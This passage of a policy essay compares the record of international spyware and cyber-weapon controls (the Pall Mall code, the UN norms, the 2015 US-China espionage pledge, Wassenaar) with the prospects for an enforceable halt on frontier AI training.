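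None of this proves that the code has failed. It was only about a year old, it allows spyware companies to operate, and a market forecast cannot show what would have happened without it. But nobody has produced good evidence that it has worked, and Google's count of zero-days for 2025 suggests that spyware vendors could still get the flaws they needed.

The code may change who buys from whom without shrinking the market. *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, predicts that vendors will split into those that serve the signatories and those that serve governments likely to abuse the tools. Alexandra Paulus, a cyber policy expert, argued at the launch that the organisers were avoiding the issue of governments' leading role in feeding the market (Paulus (2024), in *The Pall Mall Process on Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*). She has since credited the code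 with starting new debates inside governments. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, told Panagiotopoulos that the process encourages further use of spyware by treating it as normal.

### The UN norms and the silence on espionage

United Nations talks concern how states use hacking tools, regardless of who made them. The talks began in 1998, when Russia proposed a binding agreement, and in 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one norm, states should not knowingly conduct or support cyber operations that violate their obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. Under others, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. The General Assembly later endorsed the norms by consensus.

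The infrastructure norm does not clearly forbid breaking into a power company's network and waiting. Volt Typhoon's alleged intrusions into American networks were of this kind and caused no known blackout. *UN Norms*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes a further norm against placing malware on other countries' infrastructure in peacetime, but concedes that agreement would be difficult.

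Espionage was too sensitive to include. States generally accept that other states spy, and the major powers refuse to discuss their own spying in this forum. No major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations either, and these are hard to separate from espionage because both start with secret access to someone else's network. Russia and China opposed direct references to the laws of war, arguing that these would legitimise conflict in cyberspace. RUSI adds that some Western governments were content with the impasse because it left them free to act. Excluding the hardest subjects made agreement on the norms possible, but the norms then barely covered most of what intelligence services do.

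The United States and China reached a narrow agreement on espionage in 2015. Each promised not to hack to steal trade secrets that would give its own companies a commercial advantage, which implicitly left both free to spy for national security. But they had not agreed on what national security covered. RUSI says the deal collapsed after a few months, partly because China considered acquiring technology for its industries a matter of national security.

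A permanent UN body now continues the talks. It held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026 (UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*). It decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule, and it cannot verify compliance. RUSI considers a cyber equivalent of the nuclear inspectorate technically difficult and politically unacceptable.

### Lessons for a training halt

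Wassenaar's members were able to fix their definition by exempting specific defensive acts, such as reporting a flaw to the software's maker. A rule can't separate defensive training from offensive training in the same way, because the same run improves a model's ability to repair code and to attack it. Negotiators could instead exempt defenders' use of existing models and the work of building better software around them. They should test the wording on ordinary defensive tasks before they sign. The United States agreed to the 2013 text before hearing most of the objections, and was delayed eight years as a result.

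These precedents give little reason to expect that states will restrict their own intelligence services. The Pall Mall Process is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not cover tools that governments make for themselves. A training halt would be easier to accept in one respect. Governments would not have to agree on whether espionage is legitimate, since their spies could keep hacking with the models they already had. But any exception for national security training would need a precise definition. Otherwise, each side could decide for itself what the exception covered, as happened with the 2015 pledge.

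The spyware trade has dozens of makers, so a rule that binds half of them still leaves buyers plenty of choice. Frontier training is far more concentrated. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the field, but if either refused, the halt might gain only a few months. China is not a member of Wassenaar and was not among the first supporters of Pall Mall, so neither is a precedent for bringing it into a binding agreement on a technology it values.

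Wassenaar also applies at a later stage than a training halt would. A licensing officer considers a finished product, a named customer and a destination, and can refuse one sale while allowing the next. The company may keep developing the product and selling it at home. The closest equivalent for AI is a release limit such as the June order, which left Anthropic free to train new models. A training halt has to take effect before there is a product or a customer to examine, and it stops the useful versions along with the dangerous ones. The record of export controls is therefore better evidence of whether governments can limit access to AI models than of whether they can stop companies from making them.

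### Where the comparison fails

A few skilled people with ordinary computers can write an exploit, then send it abroad in seconds, and officials may never learn that it exists. Frontier training, by contrast, needs large sites and thousands of scarce chips, which inspectors could count. This difference is the best reason to think that a halt could be enforced even though controls on hacking tools have let so many through. RUSI's doubts about inspecting cyber operations therefore do not apply directly to inspecting training.

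The advantage applies to training and largely disappears once the model exists. A thief can copy its weights, much as the Shadow Brokers copied the NSA's tools, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Governments then have to control software that others can copy and run, as they have tried to do with spyware since 2013.

The other difference is motive, which could work against a halt. RUSI argues that serious arms control began after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into talking, and that cyberattacks have never posed a threat on that scale. Governments would give up much more under a training halt than they did under the UN norms, because a halt would hold back medicine, science and business along with hacking. If they feared only more of the cyberattacks they already live with, they would have little more reason to accept a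 halt than they have had to restrain their own hackers.
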